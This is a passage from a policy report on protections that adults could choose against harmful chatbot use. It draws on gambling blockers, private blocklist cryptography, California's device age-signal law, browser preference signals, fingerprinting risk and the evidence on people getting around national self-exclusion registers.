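Many people never get as far as installing a blocker. GamCare's *TalkBanStop Evaluation Report* (2026) covers a British partnership that combines GamCare's telephone helpline with Gamban and a national self-exclusion register. Helpline advisers send callers a link to a free Gamban licence:

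| Year | Links sent | Sign-ups | Share lost before sign-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 13,015 | 9,290 | 29% |
| 2024–25 | 12,197 | 6,426 | 47% |
| 2025–26 (to date) | 12,207 | 7,144 | 41% |

GamCare suggests that changes to how people claimed the licence may explain the drop after the first year. These people had just asked for help, so a clinician who recommends a chatbot blocker would probably do better to install it with the patient during the appointment.

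The evaluation also included an online session with 55 users, of whom 68% said that using more than one part of the service made it much easier to reduce their gambling. Participants complained about complicated installation, incompatible devices, and software that seemed too easy to remove on some devices. They came from a survey of 1,767 Gamban users, so the session left out people who gave up before installing Gamban. GamCare, which did the evaluation, is also one of the partners it evaluated.

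None of these three studies randomly assigned people to use a blocker, so they are weaker evidence than the randomised trial of social media limits that Brookings described. They are more useful for showing where blockers fail. Gamblers' other options may not work for chatbots either. In *Voluntary Self-Exclusion and Contingency Management*, a British study of how people view these tools, participants were most willing to recommend bank blocks on gambling payments, which scored 6.2 out of 7 in one sample, against 5.7 for Gamban. But many chatbots are free to use, so a bank block would rarely stop someone from using them.

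### Checking against a hidden list

A domain filter for chatbots needs a list of services to block. If the list is readable, someone in crisis could use it to find chatbots to try on another device. Keeping the list on a company's server hides it, but the company then sees what each person looks up.

Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues (2023), in *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting*, proposed a way to avoid both problems. The researchers, all at Google, had scams, malware and illegal images in mind. Their designs use private set intersection, which lets two parties find out whether they hold the same item without showing each other anything else. A common form of it works like this:

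1. The device converts the item it wants to check, such as a web address, into a scrambled number *h*. It raises *h* to a secret random power *r* and sends the result, *h*ʳ, to the company that holds the list.
2. The company raises this to its own secret power *k* and returns *h*ʳᵏ.
3. The device removes *r*, which leaves *h*ᵏ.
4. The device looks for *h*ᵏ in a table that the company has already sent it, which contains every listed item after the same treatment with *k*.

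The arithmetic uses a number system in which working out a secret power from the result is impractical. The company therefore can't recover the address, and the device can't turn the table back into a readable list. A user can still check whether a service is on the list by trying to open it, but only one service at a time.

Because the list is secret, the company could quietly add a news site or a political group. Thomas and colleagues add digital signatures that prove where each entry came from, and a Merkle tree, a structure in which the company scrambles the entries together in pairs, then does the same with the results until a single value remains, which it publishes. When a device finds a match, the company has to supply the intermediate values that connect the entry to the published value, about 20 of them for a list of a million. If scrambling the entry with these values produces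 the published one, the device has proof that the entry is on the same list everyone else gets, so the company can't block something for just one person.

The proposal has two kinds of outside auditor. One has permission to see the whole list and the evidence behind it. The other, who could be a judge, a journalist or any member of the public, sees only what a user chooses to hand over and the public values needed to verify it. A user who thinks an entry is wrong can therefore prove that the block happened and contest it. This would make it harder for a company to extend a self-chosen protection beyond what the user agreed to.

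The method suits lists of known items, such as addresses or files. It can't recognise a harmful conversation, since the wording is new each time. Thomas and colleagues also exclude users who tamper with the software on their own device from their security model. A person in crisis may well tamper with it, so the hidden list would still need a lock on the device to stop them removing the check.

### Where a device block stops

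The most obvious gap is a second device. Treatment providers and other specialists told Talbot that blocking software works best when it is on every device a person uses, but some gamblers couldn't afford that. Others thought they didn't need it because they gambled on only one or two apps. Someone attached to a particular companion character might feel the same way, since a different chatbot on an old tablet wouldn't be the same companion. Apple can share Screen Time settings between a person's devices, though Tech Lockdown advises against this because it can weaken the lock. Neither approach covers a work laptop or a friend's phone.

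Blocking one company's app or website may not block its model everywhere, because chatbots are also built into other products. Siri AI is part of the iPhone's software, and Protect Young Eyes, which advises parents, warned that an iOS 26 feature for searching screenshots also led to ChatGPT. When a search engine or messaging app includes a chatbot, a domain filter may have to block the whole service or leave the chatbot available. The operating system's maker could more easily offer a single switch for all the chatbots it builds in.

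Schemes that depend on a provider can't control a model that runs on the person's own computer. A domain filter might block the download, but once installed, the model can work offline. A management profile that allows only approved programs could stop it from running, but this is a severe restriction on a personal computer, and a person who knows how to install a model may also know how to remove the profile. Installing a model for the first time takes some effort, which may deter someone acting on impulse, but a model they installed while well would be ready to use in a crisis.

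## Operating-system and browser signals sent to every service

A lock on a phone can close a chatbot, but the provider can much more easily change how the chatbot answers. If the operating system or browser signaled the person's choice to each provider, the person would choose a protection only once, and each provider would apply it on the servers that already handle the conversation.

California will require something very similar for age from 1 January 2027, and its law is the nearest thing to a working template.

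### How California's age signal works

The Digital Age Assurance Act began as a bill called AB 1043, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. A second bill, AB 1856, amended it on 10 September 2026, before any of it had taken effect. Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reproduces, the signal works like this:

1. When someone sets up an account on a phone or computer, the operating system asks for the age or birth date of the device's primary user. An adult answers, for themselves or for their child, and nobody has to check the answer.
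2. The operating system turns the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. When the user downloads and launches an app, its developer has to request the signal from the operating system or the app store, through an interface that answers in real time.
4. The developer receives the bracket and uses it to comply with whatever other laws apply to people of that age. It can't ask for more information than it needs, or pass the signal to anyone else for a purpose the Act doesn't require.

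Many laws that protect children apply only when a company actually knows that a user is a child, which gives companies a reason not to find out. Under the Act, a developer that receives a signal counts as having "actual knowledge" of the user's age range, even if it deliberately ignores the signal. This also applies on the developer's website when the user logs in or creates an account there from the same device. But if the developer has clear and convincing information that the signal is wrong, such as the age a parent entered for a child's profile on a family streaming account, it has to go by that information.

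The state's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for an intentional one. Private individuals can't sue under the Act. Companies that make a good-faith effort to comply aren't liable if the signal is wrong. The Act also doesn't create liability when someone other than the primary user uses a shared tablet.

The Act exempts anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. Tom's Hardware's *California introduces age verification law for all operating systems* had pointed out that the original wording covered versions of Linux, many of which have no central accounts or legal staff. For devices set up before 2027, operating-system makers have until 1 July to start asking for the user's age.

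The Act does not specify how an app should treat a 15-year-old differently from an adult, as Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* noted of the original version. Infobae's *California prohibirá desde 2027 los feeds personalizados y la reproducción automática* (2026) describes two laws that do, which Newsom signed on the same day as AB 1856. AB 1709 bars social media companies from giving under-16s personalised feeds and autoplay, and relies on the signal to establish who is under 16. SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, requires operators of companion chatbots that admit minors to provide parental controls, usage limits and a crisis protocol from July 2027. A signal for adults would likewise need one rule for sending it and another for what a chatbot does on receiving it.

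The web is the largest gap. As it stood in April 2026, AB 1856 would have required browsers to pass the signal to any website that has to verify ages (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1856*, 2026). Legislators later removed that requirement, as they had dropped websites from AB 1043 the year before. So a chatbot company with an app in a store has to request the signal, but a company that offers its chatbot only through a website doesn't. Someone who uses a chatbot's website without logging in also seems to fall outside the Act, since its rule about websites concerns accounts.

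### Replacing the age with a choice

None of the laws or technical standards described here lets an adult send a chosen level of protection that chatbots must apply. California's signal carries only an age range. Apple or Google could add a separate signal, and chatbot companies could obey it, but both steps would be voluntary.

An adult in California could get some protections across apps by telling their phone they were 16, since nobody checks. But every app, including their bank's, would then have to treat them as 16. A chatbot company that knew they were an adult would have to disregard the signal.

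New York's Child Data Protection Act, in force since June 2025, comes closer. It applies to a user whose device signals that they are, or "shall be treated as", a minor (New York State Senate, *Respecting user-provided age flags*, 2024). Nguyen, in *Trick-or-Track*, reads this as binding regardless of the user's actual age, so an adult could apparently ask for a child's protections. However, those protections concern personal data, such as a ban on selling it, and don't affect how a chatbot talks. The law also doesn't require anyone to build the setting. A lawyer told Privacy Daily (2025) that businesses must accept such a signal but people don't have to use one. The signal must also follow regulations that the state's attorney general had not yet issued as of The National Law Review's *Making Sense of the Major Changes for Minors Online* (2026).

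Much of California's design would carry over to an adult's choice, but several details would have to change:

| Feature | California's age signal | A signal for self-chosen protection |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | An adult, when setting up the device | The adult it protects, at any time |
| Content | One of four age brackets | One of a few levels, including "none" |
| When the service asks | When the user downloads and launches the app, but not necessarily at later logins | At the start of every conversation |
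| Lowering the protection | No waiting period | A removal delay |
| If no signal arrives | The Act sets no rule | An account that has received a level keeps it |
| Penalty | Per affected child | Per affected user |

The timing matters because age changes slowly and predictably, while someone might install a chatbot in January and decide in March that they want protection from it. An app that asked only in January would not receive the new preference. The Act also bars companies from prompting users to change the age they have entered. That rule would be useful here unchanged, because a chatbot that benefits from long conversations should not be able to suggest that a user lower their protection.

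Self-declaration is a weak way to check age, but it suits a protection that people choose for themselves. Biometric Update's *App store age brackets power California age assurance law* (2026) reports the criticism that, under California's approach, a 15-year-old who wants to see pornography will claim to be 18. An adult who chooses a protection while well has no such reason to lie, and nobody else is better placed to verify the choice.

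The signal should carry a protection level but never the user's reason for choosing it. Level 1 might mean regular breaks and no romantic role-play. Level 2 could add shorter conversations and a rule against agreeing that the user has a special mission or that people are plotting against them. Someone who has had a manic episode might choose level 2, and so might someone who was up until four every morning talking to a companion character. The provider would apply the same protections to both without learning why either of them chose that level.

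A single scale wouldn't suit everyone. A widower might want a strict time limit but also want to talk freely about death. Separate switches for time, roles and subjects would suit him better but would make his device easier to recognise. Personal warning signs and the name of a trusted contact are too revealing to send to every service, so they would have to stay in one account or on the device.

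The provider's app would request the level at the start of each conversation, and the server would attach it to that conversation. Ordinary software could enforce the time limits. For roles and subjects, the provider would add written instructions to the ones its model already receives, and repeat them as the conversation grew so that the model kept following them. A second model could check each reply before the user sees it. If every provider defined level 2 differently, users couldn't know what they had signed up for, so a standard would have to list the minimum behaviour for each level. Regulators could test for that behaviour with simulated conversations lasting hundreds of messages.

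It would also have to define which services must obey. SB 1119 covers systems that respond like a human, meet social needs and can keep up a relationship over several conversations, but excludes customer service bots and some video game characters. That definition might miss a general assistant that someone uses mostly for spreadsheets until they stop sleeping and start asking it about hidden messages. A wider definition would also cover search engines, word processors and many small companies. One provision in the Digital Age Assurance Act would help with phone makers' own chatbots, because it requires operating-system makers to hold their own apps to at least the same restrictions as everyone else's.

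### Do Not Track, Global Privacy Control and "safe"

Browsers have sent signals like this for years. When a browser requests a page, it includes short lines of text called headers, which can carry a preference. These are very easy for the browser to send and for the website to read. Three such signals are technically very similar but have had very different results.

Users could turn on Do Not Track, a browser signal, to ask websites not to follow them from site to site. The major browsers began adding it in about 2011, but advertisers and privacy groups never agreed on what counted as tracking. When Microsoft announced that it would turn the signal on by default, advertisers objected that it no longer reflected a user's choice. The World Wide Web Consortium, which writes web standards, closed its working group in 2019 without finishing a standard for the signal. A law California had already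 passed only required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal, so they could comply by saying they ignored it. Nguyen says most websites and browsers still don't support it, partly because no law requires them to.

Global Privacy Control is an equally simple signal that tells a website not to sell the user's personal data or share it for targeted advertising. The difference is that California had already given people a legal right to demand this, and its regulators accepted the signal as a way to exercise that right. In 2022 the cosmetics company Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. Nguyen lists seven other states that legally require businesses to respect opt-out signals, and notes that Global Privacy Control is the only such signal state enforcers have approved.

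Even then, websites had to obey a signal that many browsers didn't offer. A newer Californian law, AB 566, requires browsers to include an opt-out setting from 1 January 2027. In *California’s Opt Me Out Act (AB 566) Is Coming* (2026), the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner tells businesses to expect many more opt-out requests.

The "safe" preference is the signal closest in purpose to a self-chosen protection. Mark Nottingham described it in RFC 8674 in 2019. When the setting is on, the browser adds "Prefer: safe" to its requests, asking each website to leave out objectionable content. RFC 8674 deliberately leaves "safe" undefined, so each website decides what it means and whether to respond. It also warns that a malicious site could use the preference to pick out people who want protection and show them something worse. RFC 8674 isn't an official internet standard, and browsers don't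 have to support it.

| Signal | What it asks for | Who decides what that means | Must services obey? | Must anyone offer the setting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Track | No tracking across websites | Nobody settled it | No | No |
| Global Privacy Control | No sale or sharing of personal data | The law | Yes, in California and some other states | Browsers, in California from 2027 |
| "Safe" preference | No objectionable content | Each website | No | No |
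| New York's flag | A minor's data protections | The law, with regulations still missing | Yes | No |
| California's age signal | Treatment according to age | Other laws | Yes | Operating systems, from 2027 |

Global Privacy Control succeeded where Do Not Track failed because the request had a legal meaning and ignoring it could be expensive. Compliance with a chatbot signal would be harder to define. A regulator can check fairly easily whether a website passes data to an advertising company, but judging whether a chatbot encouraged a delusion requires reading the conversation carefully.

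### More than one device

A setting on a phone doesn't apply to the same person's laptop unless something copies it there. Usually, the person signs in on both devices to an account with the company that makes the operating system or browser, and the company stores the setting and sends it to each device. This brings back much of what the signal was supposed to avoid. The protection depends on one platform account, so it doesn't reach a laptop from another manufacturer, and a device stops receiving changes when the person signs out. The company also learns which protection the person has chosen, and it usually knows their name and payment card.

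Encryption can hide the setting from the platform. The person's devices share a secret key that the platform never receives. The phone encrypts the setting with this key before uploading it, and the laptop decrypts it after downloading it. Firefox already synchronises passwords and bookmarks this way.

The platform would still see which account had a stored setting, which devices downloaded it and when it changed. If only people with a protection had such a record, its existence would reveal the choice the encryption was meant to hide. Every account should therefore have a record of the same size, with "none" as the value for most people, and devices should refresh it on a regular schedule even if nothing has changed. Since the platform can't read the record, the devices would have to enforce the removal delay. The record could include the date a lower level takes effect, and each device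 would keep the old level until then.

Encrypted synchronisation protects the person's privacy from the platform, but it still requires an account and doesn't cover a borrowed phone. Two devices could exchange the setting directly, for instance by one scanning a code on the other's screen. This would work across manufacturers and without an account, but the person would have to do it for every device while they were well.

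If a user's phone sends level 2 and their office laptop sends nothing, the chatbot company could also keep level 2 on the account wherever they log in. California's privacy regulations already contain a similar rule for opt-out signals. When a business knows who a customer is, it can't treat a later visit without the signal as permission to start selling their data. The same rule for chatbots would stop users from escaping a protection by switching off the signal and logging in to the same account, but they could still open a new account on a device that sent no signal.

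The drawback is that the provider then has a lasting record of the level, attached to an account. The provider could also save the wrong person's choice. Someone who checks their own account on a friend's protected phone shouldn't keep the friend's protection afterwards, so the provider would have to ask before making the level permanent. Tom's Hardware reports that Newsom raised a related concern when he signed AB 1043, about accounts that families share and profiles that one person uses on several devices.

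### How much the signal gives away

A signal makes its sender easier to recognise even if it doesn't include a name. In information theory, this is measured in bits, each of which halves the number of people the sender could be. If a share *p* of users send a signal, it reveals −log₂(*p*) bits, so a signal sent by one user in 100 reveals about 6.6 bits. Singling out one person on Earth takes about 33 bits, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, slightly more than the world's population. On its own, that 6.6-bit signal narrows the search to around 80 million people.

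But a chatbot provider only has to pick someone out from among its own users. For the chatbot with 1,000,000 users, 10,000 of whom have opted in to a protection, 20 bits of information would be enough. A device's model, language, time zone and screen size already reveal a lot. If 200 of the million users share the same combination, it provides 12.3 bits. If the protection is as common in that group as among all users, only about two of them will send the signal. The signal adds 6.6 bits, bringing the total to 18.9, almost enough to identify one user.

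Offering several levels of protection makes this worse, because the rarer levels reveal more. If only 500 of the million choose the strictest level, sending it reveals 11 bits, and anyone in the group of 200 who chose it would probably be the only one. Five separate on-off switches would allow 32 combinations, some of which might belong to a single user. Sending nothing reveals only about 0.01 bits, since 99% of people do the same. Apple removed Do Not Track from Safari in 2019 partly because websites could use the setting to recognise people who had turned it on.

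The best remedy is to make the signal common. If it also covered popular features such as break reminders, and a fifth of users sent it as a result, it would reveal only 2.3 bits of identifying information. New York's wording offers another way, perhaps by accident. A device that signals "treat this user as a minor" sends the same message for a 15-year-old as for an adult who wants protection. If the million users included 150,000 minors and 10,000 such adults, and all of them sent the flag, it would reveal 2.6 bits instead of 6.6, and the provider would usually assume the sender was a teenager. However, the adults would have to accept protections designed for teenagers.

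Sending the signal to fewer companies also helps. A browser normally sends a header with every request, including requests to advertisers whose content appears on the page. Under California's Act, the operating system provides its signal when an app or store requests it, and nobody may request it unless a law requires them to. A browser could likewise disclose a user's chatbot level only to services with a duty to apply it. Neither approach addresses what a provider might infer about the user's health, which is a separate problem from whether it can recognise them.

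### Objections and court challenges

The most persistent critic of California's law is the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. It dropped its opposition to AB 1856 in July 2026, after legislators removed the duties on browsers and websites, but Alajaji (2026), writing for the group in *A.B. 1856*, still argued that nobody should have to provide their age to use the internet. In a longer article, EFF argues that developers will respond to the signal by excluding all minors, because that is safer than working out what the law allows. It adds that poorer families often share devices, that small developers will struggle to comply, and that data breaches become more likely when more companies hold age information.

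Buffy Wicks, the assemblymember who wrote both bills, told the committee that the framework was "privacy-first". Tom's Hardware quotes her as saying that it avoids constitutional problems because it deals with age, not content. According to the committee's analysis, the alternatives are worse because checking documents or faces means giving sensitive data to dozens of platforms. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank, argued more generally in its comments on New York's law that device signals save people from having to manage their privacy separately on every service.

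A voluntary signal for adults would avoid the objection to forcing everyone to declare something. The risk of exclusion would remain, and might be greater, because a provider worried about lawsuits could refuse to serve anyone who sends a protection level. The law would have to forbid this, since it would punish people for being careful. It would probably also have to limit a provider's liability for harm to a user whose level it had applied properly. Shared devices would need a separate profile for each person, or one family member's level would apply to everybody.

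Supporters of the age signal have some reason to think it will survive. No court had tested the Act by July 2026, as Alajaji noted, but no suit against it appears to have followed, and in late November Alajaji still expected it to start on time (*New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect*, 2026). AB 1709, which depends on the signal, is in more danger. Google, Meta and TikTok sued over it in early November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026). They argue that restricting feeds violates their right to free speech. If they win, the signal will still exist, but apps will have to do less in response to it.

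The nearest court test is of a Texas law that goes further than California's, requiring app stores to verify ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads anything. Utah, Louisiana and Alabama have similar laws that take effect in 2027, according to The Legal 500's *The Reach Of State App Store Accountability Laws Expands In 2027* (2026). A federal judge blocked the Texas law in December 2025, comparing it to making every bookshop check its customers' ages at the door. An appeals court let the state enforce it from the following May while the case continued, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene that July, as Cobler and Nguyen reported in *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect* (2026). The appeals court reasoned that the law at most regulates commercial transactions, so the state has less to prove than if it restricted speech directly, according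 to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Texas Age Verification / Parental Consent Requirements for App Stores Likely Constitutional* (2026), which quotes the ruling.

That reasoning would protect the part of an adult scheme that makes devices send a level, but it would do less for the part that tells chatbots how to respond. A rule against encouraging someone's belief that they have a special mission, for example, plainly regulates what the chatbot says. Meta's lawyers object to the state becoming an editor of online speech, and chatbot companies could make the same complaint. Their opponents could reply that the request comes from the user. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders order a company to stop mailing them material they found sexually provocative. But that company only had to stop sending mail, whereas a chatbot would have to keep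 responding and say something different.

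## Shared self-exclusion registers and how often people get around them

A self-exclusion register is a shared list of people who have asked companies to refuse them a service. Every participating company has to check the list, so the protection doesn't depend on a signal that the user could withhold. The company should then turn away anyone on the list, whichever device they use and however many accounts they try to open, as long as it can tell who they are.

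Several countries have national self-exclusion registers for gambling, and researchers have measured how often people get around one of them. These registers provide the closest evidence on how a chatbot register might work, although gambling companies know far more about their customers than most chatbot providers do.

| | Gamstop (Great Britain) | Spelpaus (Sweden) | BetStop (Australia) |
|---|---|---|---|
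| Start | 2018, compulsory for licensed operators since 2020 | January 2019 | August 2023 |
| Who runs it | The Gamstop Group | The Swedish Gambling Authority | A contractor, overseen by the media regulator |
| What it covers | Licensed online gambling | Most licensed gambling, online and in person | Licensed online and telephone betting |
| Terms | Six months to five years | One, three or six months, or open-ended with a minimum of 12 months | Three months to a lifetime |
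| People currently excluded | 614,738 (July 2026) | About 110,000 (published January 2025) | 35,135 (December 2025) |

Gamstop's list is by far the longest, and Gamstop (2026) reported 16% more sign-ups in the first half of the year than a year earlier. The Australian figure comes from *BetStop* (2026), published by ACMA, the regulator that oversees the register. Another 19,724 people had signed up since 2023 and either completed their term or left early.

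All three have gaps even within legal gambling. BetStop doesn't cover betting in person, and Spelpaus leaves out lottery tickets sold in shops and low-stakes casino tables in restaurants. Britain has a separate register for betting shops, which has just over 9,000 people on it (SBC News, 2026).

### From sign-up to refusal

Australian law required a review of BetStop after its first year, so its workings are unusually well documented. Eccles (2025) explains in the *Report of the Statutory Review of BetStop* that people sign up with their name, date of birth, address, email address and phone number. The system confirms the email address and phone number by sending an email and a one-time code, and checks the other details against an official document such as a driving licence or passport. People then choose how long to exclude themselves. They can also name up to five supporters, who receive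 a message if the person tries to leave early.

More than half of sign-ups take less than five minutes. Eccles wanted the process to be quick because many people sign up at a vulnerable moment. Gamstop saw a similar pattern during the 2026 World Cup, when sign-ups usually fell during England matches and rose afterwards, especially on the next working day.

Betting companies check customers against BetStop without receiving its list. A company sends the register a customer's details, and software compares them with the entries and replies in 2.5 milliseconds on average. If they match, the company must refuse bets, close any account the person has, pay out the balance and stop sending marketing. Some companies wanted the register to send them each new name instead. Eccles rejected this because close to 200 companies of very different sizes would then hold the list, and nobody could guarantee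 its privacy.

The drawback is that the register also receives details about people who never signed up. Companies had made 21.9 billion checks by the end of 2024, or about 44 million a day, and the great majority must have been on such people.

Swedish gambling companies must check Spelpaus every time someone registers or logs in (Miles, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023, *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder*). In Australia, companies decide how often to check, but the government charges them based on how many checks they make. Several companies complained that this discourages checking. Eccles kept the charge, noting that companies that check less often are more likely to break the law and face a penalty.

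The registers depend on legal enforcement against gambling companies. Britain made the Gamstop register compulsory for licensed operators in 2020, two years after its launch, according to *Rethinking self-exclusion and its role in gambling harm reduction*, a publication by IAGR, an international association of gambling regulators. In May 2025 the Gambling Commission, which regulates gambling in Britain, suspended an operator for not taking part. In Australia, a company breaks the law if it opens an account for someone on the register, accepts their bet or sends them direct marketing. The Australian regulator, ACMA, had opened 21 investigations by August 2025.

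### Terms, renewal and what remains afterwards

Many people choose a long exclusion when they can. More than half of those on Gamstop have chosen the five-year maximum, and 38% of people on BetStop have chosen a lifetime exclusion. Younger people are more likely to choose a short one, and 38% of them choose Gamstop's six-month minimum.

The registers differ in whether people can leave early. Nobody can leave Spelpaus before their term ends. Australians can apply to leave BetStop after three months, but they have to discuss it with a counsellor, psychologist or doctor, sign a statutory declaration that they did, and wait another seven days. About 2% of BetStop users have left early. Some critics told Eccles that leaving early was too easy, and he recommended considering stronger evidence that the discussion took place. He also wanted to close a gap that lets people who have been on the register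 before skip the three-month minimum.

For someone in a manic episode, the three-month minimum would help much more than the seven-day removal delay. After three months, the outcome would depend on whether the doctor or counsellor recognised the mania, and even if they did, the person would still be free to leave the register.

BetStop emails people two weeks before their exclusion ends and again afterwards. Some people argued that these emails could prompt a return to gambling, but Eccles left them unchanged because over 4,000 people have extended their exclusion and over 5,800 have signed up again after it ended. Gamstop now offers a five-year term that renews automatically unless the person opts out.

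An exclusion can leave a record after it ends. Australian law protects information about whether someone is or was on BetStop, and bars betting companies from sharing it with each other. The companies have to close the person's account but don't have to delete the information they hold about that person. Eccles recommended that companies keep a returning customer's betting history and check it for signs of harm. This makes sense for gambling, but a chatbot provider that did the same would have a permanent record of people who had once been worried about a crisis.

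### False matches and missed matches

A register check can fail in two ways. In a missed match, the check doesn't identify someone on the register, so the company serves them. In a false match, it wrongly matches a customer to someone on the register, so the company refuses a person who never signed up to be excluded.

BetStop reports a match only when several details agree. It can miss people by accident because the register holds their full legal name, while betting companies may have verified them under a preferred name and either their address or date of birth. People also move house and change phone numbers. Others change their details on purpose. Eccles cites an Australian news report about someone on the register who lost over A$70,000 after opening a betting account with a different first name, email address and phone number.

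Fuzzy matching catches some of these cases by accepting similar details, such as "Jon Smith" and "John Smith". It also makes false matches more likely, and these can happen even with exact matching because two people can share a full name and date of birth. If 5,000 people share a name and their dates of birth are spread evenly over 60 years, about one in five will share a date of birth with someone else in the group.

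Suppose a chatbot with 1,000,000 users checks a register that lists 10,000 of them. A strict matching rule might miss 20% of the people on the list and wrongly match one in 100,000 of the rest. That would leave 2,000 people unprotected and give about ten others a limit they hadn't chosen. A looser rule might miss only 5% but wrongly match one in 1,000, leaving 500 people unprotected and restricting 990 others. The looser rule would protect 1,500 more people but wrongly restrict about 980 more. These error rates are invented, because Eccles gives no real ones for BetStop.

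Sweden can avoid much of this problem because every resident has a personal identification number. People sign up to Spelpaus through an online identification service, and a company can then check that one number against the register. Spelling mistakes and old addresses therefore matter much less, but someone can still use another person's identity.

### How many people gamble anyway

Most of the measured evidence on evasion comes from Sweden. In *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion*, Håkansson and Widinghoff (2020) surveyed 997 members of a market research panel who had gambled online at least ten times in the past year. Sixty-five had used Spelpaus, the national self-exclusion register, and 25 of them (38%) said they had gambled while excluded. Thirteen had used online casinos, but nine had bought lottery tickets in shops, which Spelpaus doesn't cover, so some of the 25 may not have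 evaded the register.

*Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023) reports a similar survey, run in May 2022, of 1,505 people who had gambled at least once in the past year. Of the 135 who had used Spelpaus, 133 answered whether they had gambled while excluded, and 65 of them (49%) had. Online casinos were again the most common choice. The paper gives their share as 82%, or 40 people, but 40 is 62% of 65, so the percentages by type of gambling seem to leave out some of the 65.

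Rates are higher among people in treatment. Håkansson and Åkesson (2022), in *Multi-operator Self-exclusion as a Harm Reduction Measure in Problem Gambling*, reviewed the records of patients who came to a specialist clinic in southern Sweden between January and the start of September 2021. Of 60 who had used Spelpaus, 41 (68%) had gambled while excluded, 28 of them on unlicensed websites. Miles and colleagues studied the same clinic from 2019 to August 2021 and found that 67 of 114 patients (59%) had gambled while excluded, 40 of them on unregistered sites and 14 with another person's identity. The two studies include some of the same patients, so their results aren't independent.

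*Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder* reports interviews with 15 people who had responded to advertisements on social media. Six of them had gambled on overseas sites while excluded. The same paper cites a survey by the Swedish regulator, which found that 25% had used unlicensed operators.

Britain's figure is much lower. An evaluation of Gamstop found that about 8% of its users had bet with unlicensed operators, according to SBC News' *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market*. At that rate, around 49,000 of the people now on the list would have done so.

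| Source | People studied | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBC News, on Gamstop's evaluation | Gamstop users | Betting with unlicensed operators | About 8% |
| Swedish regulator's survey | Gamblers who had used Spelpaus | Gambling with unlicensed operators while excluded | 25% |
| Håkansson and Widinghoff | 65 frequent online gamblers | Any gambling while excluded | 38% |
| Swedish interviews | 15 volunteers | Overseas gambling while excluded | 40% |
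| Håkansson and Komzia | 133 past-year gamblers | Any gambling while excluded | 49% |
| Miles and colleagues | 114 clinic patients | Any gambling while excluded | 59% |
| Håkansson and Åkesson | 60 patients at the same clinic | Any gambling while excluded | 68% |

There is no comparable figure for BetStop. Between its launch and August 2025, ACMA received 669 complaints about the register, 53% of them about excluded people being able to bet. Complaints about deliberate evasion were running at 20 to 30 a month. Few people who get around their own exclusion are likely to report it, although some have a financial reason to. Betting companies told Eccles that some customers had deliberately registered with incorrect details so that they could keep any winnings and use their exclusion to demand their losses back.

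### Why the figures differ

The figures differ partly because the researchers counted different things. The Swedish surveys and clinic studies included any gambling, while the two lowest figures cover only gambling with unlicensed operators. The interview paper cites the 38% and 49% as shares of people who had gambled with unlicensed operators, but neither survey's question was worded that way.

The samples are also small. With 65 people surveyed, the true figure behind the 38% could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 51%, and the one behind the 49% anywhere from 40% to 57%. Evasion may not have risen between the two surveys, especially since the earlier one recruited only frequent online gamblers.

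The survey figures are probably too high because both surveys accepted only people who had gambled in the past year. Suppose 1,000 people had been on Spelpaus for more than a year without a break, and 100 of them had gambled in the past 12 months. The survey would leave out the 900 for whom the register had worked, and all 100 who qualified would report gambling while excluded. Most people in the surveys had chosen shorter exclusions and could have gambled legally before or after, so the real distortion is smaller than this. Håkansson and Widinghoff acknowledge the problem. Clinic samples have a similar bias, since people who stopped gambling after joining the register have less reason to seek treatment.

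Panel members may also have misreported whether they used Spelpaus. Håkansson and Henzel (2020), in *Who chooses to enroll in a new national gambling self-exclusion system?*, surveyed a general panel in September 2019, when just over 41,000 people, about half a percent of Swedish adults, had signed up. Of the 1,940 panel members who answered the question, 84 (4%) said they had used it, compared with about ten if the panel had matched the population. People who join paid survey panels may be more likely to use a gambling register, but some probably misread the question or answered carelessly. One person in the 2020 survey said they had ticked "yes" by mistake. If careless respondents also said they had gambled while excluded, they would have inflated the evasion rate.

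Shame, by contrast, can make the reported rates too low. Patients may hide a relapse from their therapist, and people answering questions for Gamstop's evaluation may have played down their use of illegal sites. The clinic's records also had no information about Spelpaus for 73 of the 193 patients in the longer study. The true share of people on a register who get around it is probably well below the clinics' figures, but it could easily be higher than 8%.

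Bank records avoid some of these problems. On 28 October 2026 the Gambling Commission published a study of transactions from people who had agreed to share their bank data. *Gambling Commission Open Banking Study Tracks Illegal Gambling* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the study found 3,426 payments to illegal operators, and that most of the people who made them had also kept gambling with licensed firms. People on Gamstop shouldn't be able to gamble with those firms, so most of these customers were probably not excluded at the time, which makes it hard to treat total use of illegal sites as a measure of evasion. Bank data also covers only people who agree to share it, and can miss gambling paid for with cryptocurrency.

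That autumn, the Gambling Commission published a study of what leads people to illegal websites on 20 October and new survey data on 5 November (Gambling Commission, *Blog posts*). The survey sets the first baseline for how many people use illegal sites, so later surveys can show whether the number is rising (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission Illegal Gambling Index Sets First Baseline*). A year earlier, the Commission had found no sign of sustained growth where it had data. It had also noted that some people use these sites because they are excluded from legal ones, while others don't realise the sites are illegal.

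### Mental illness and partial protection

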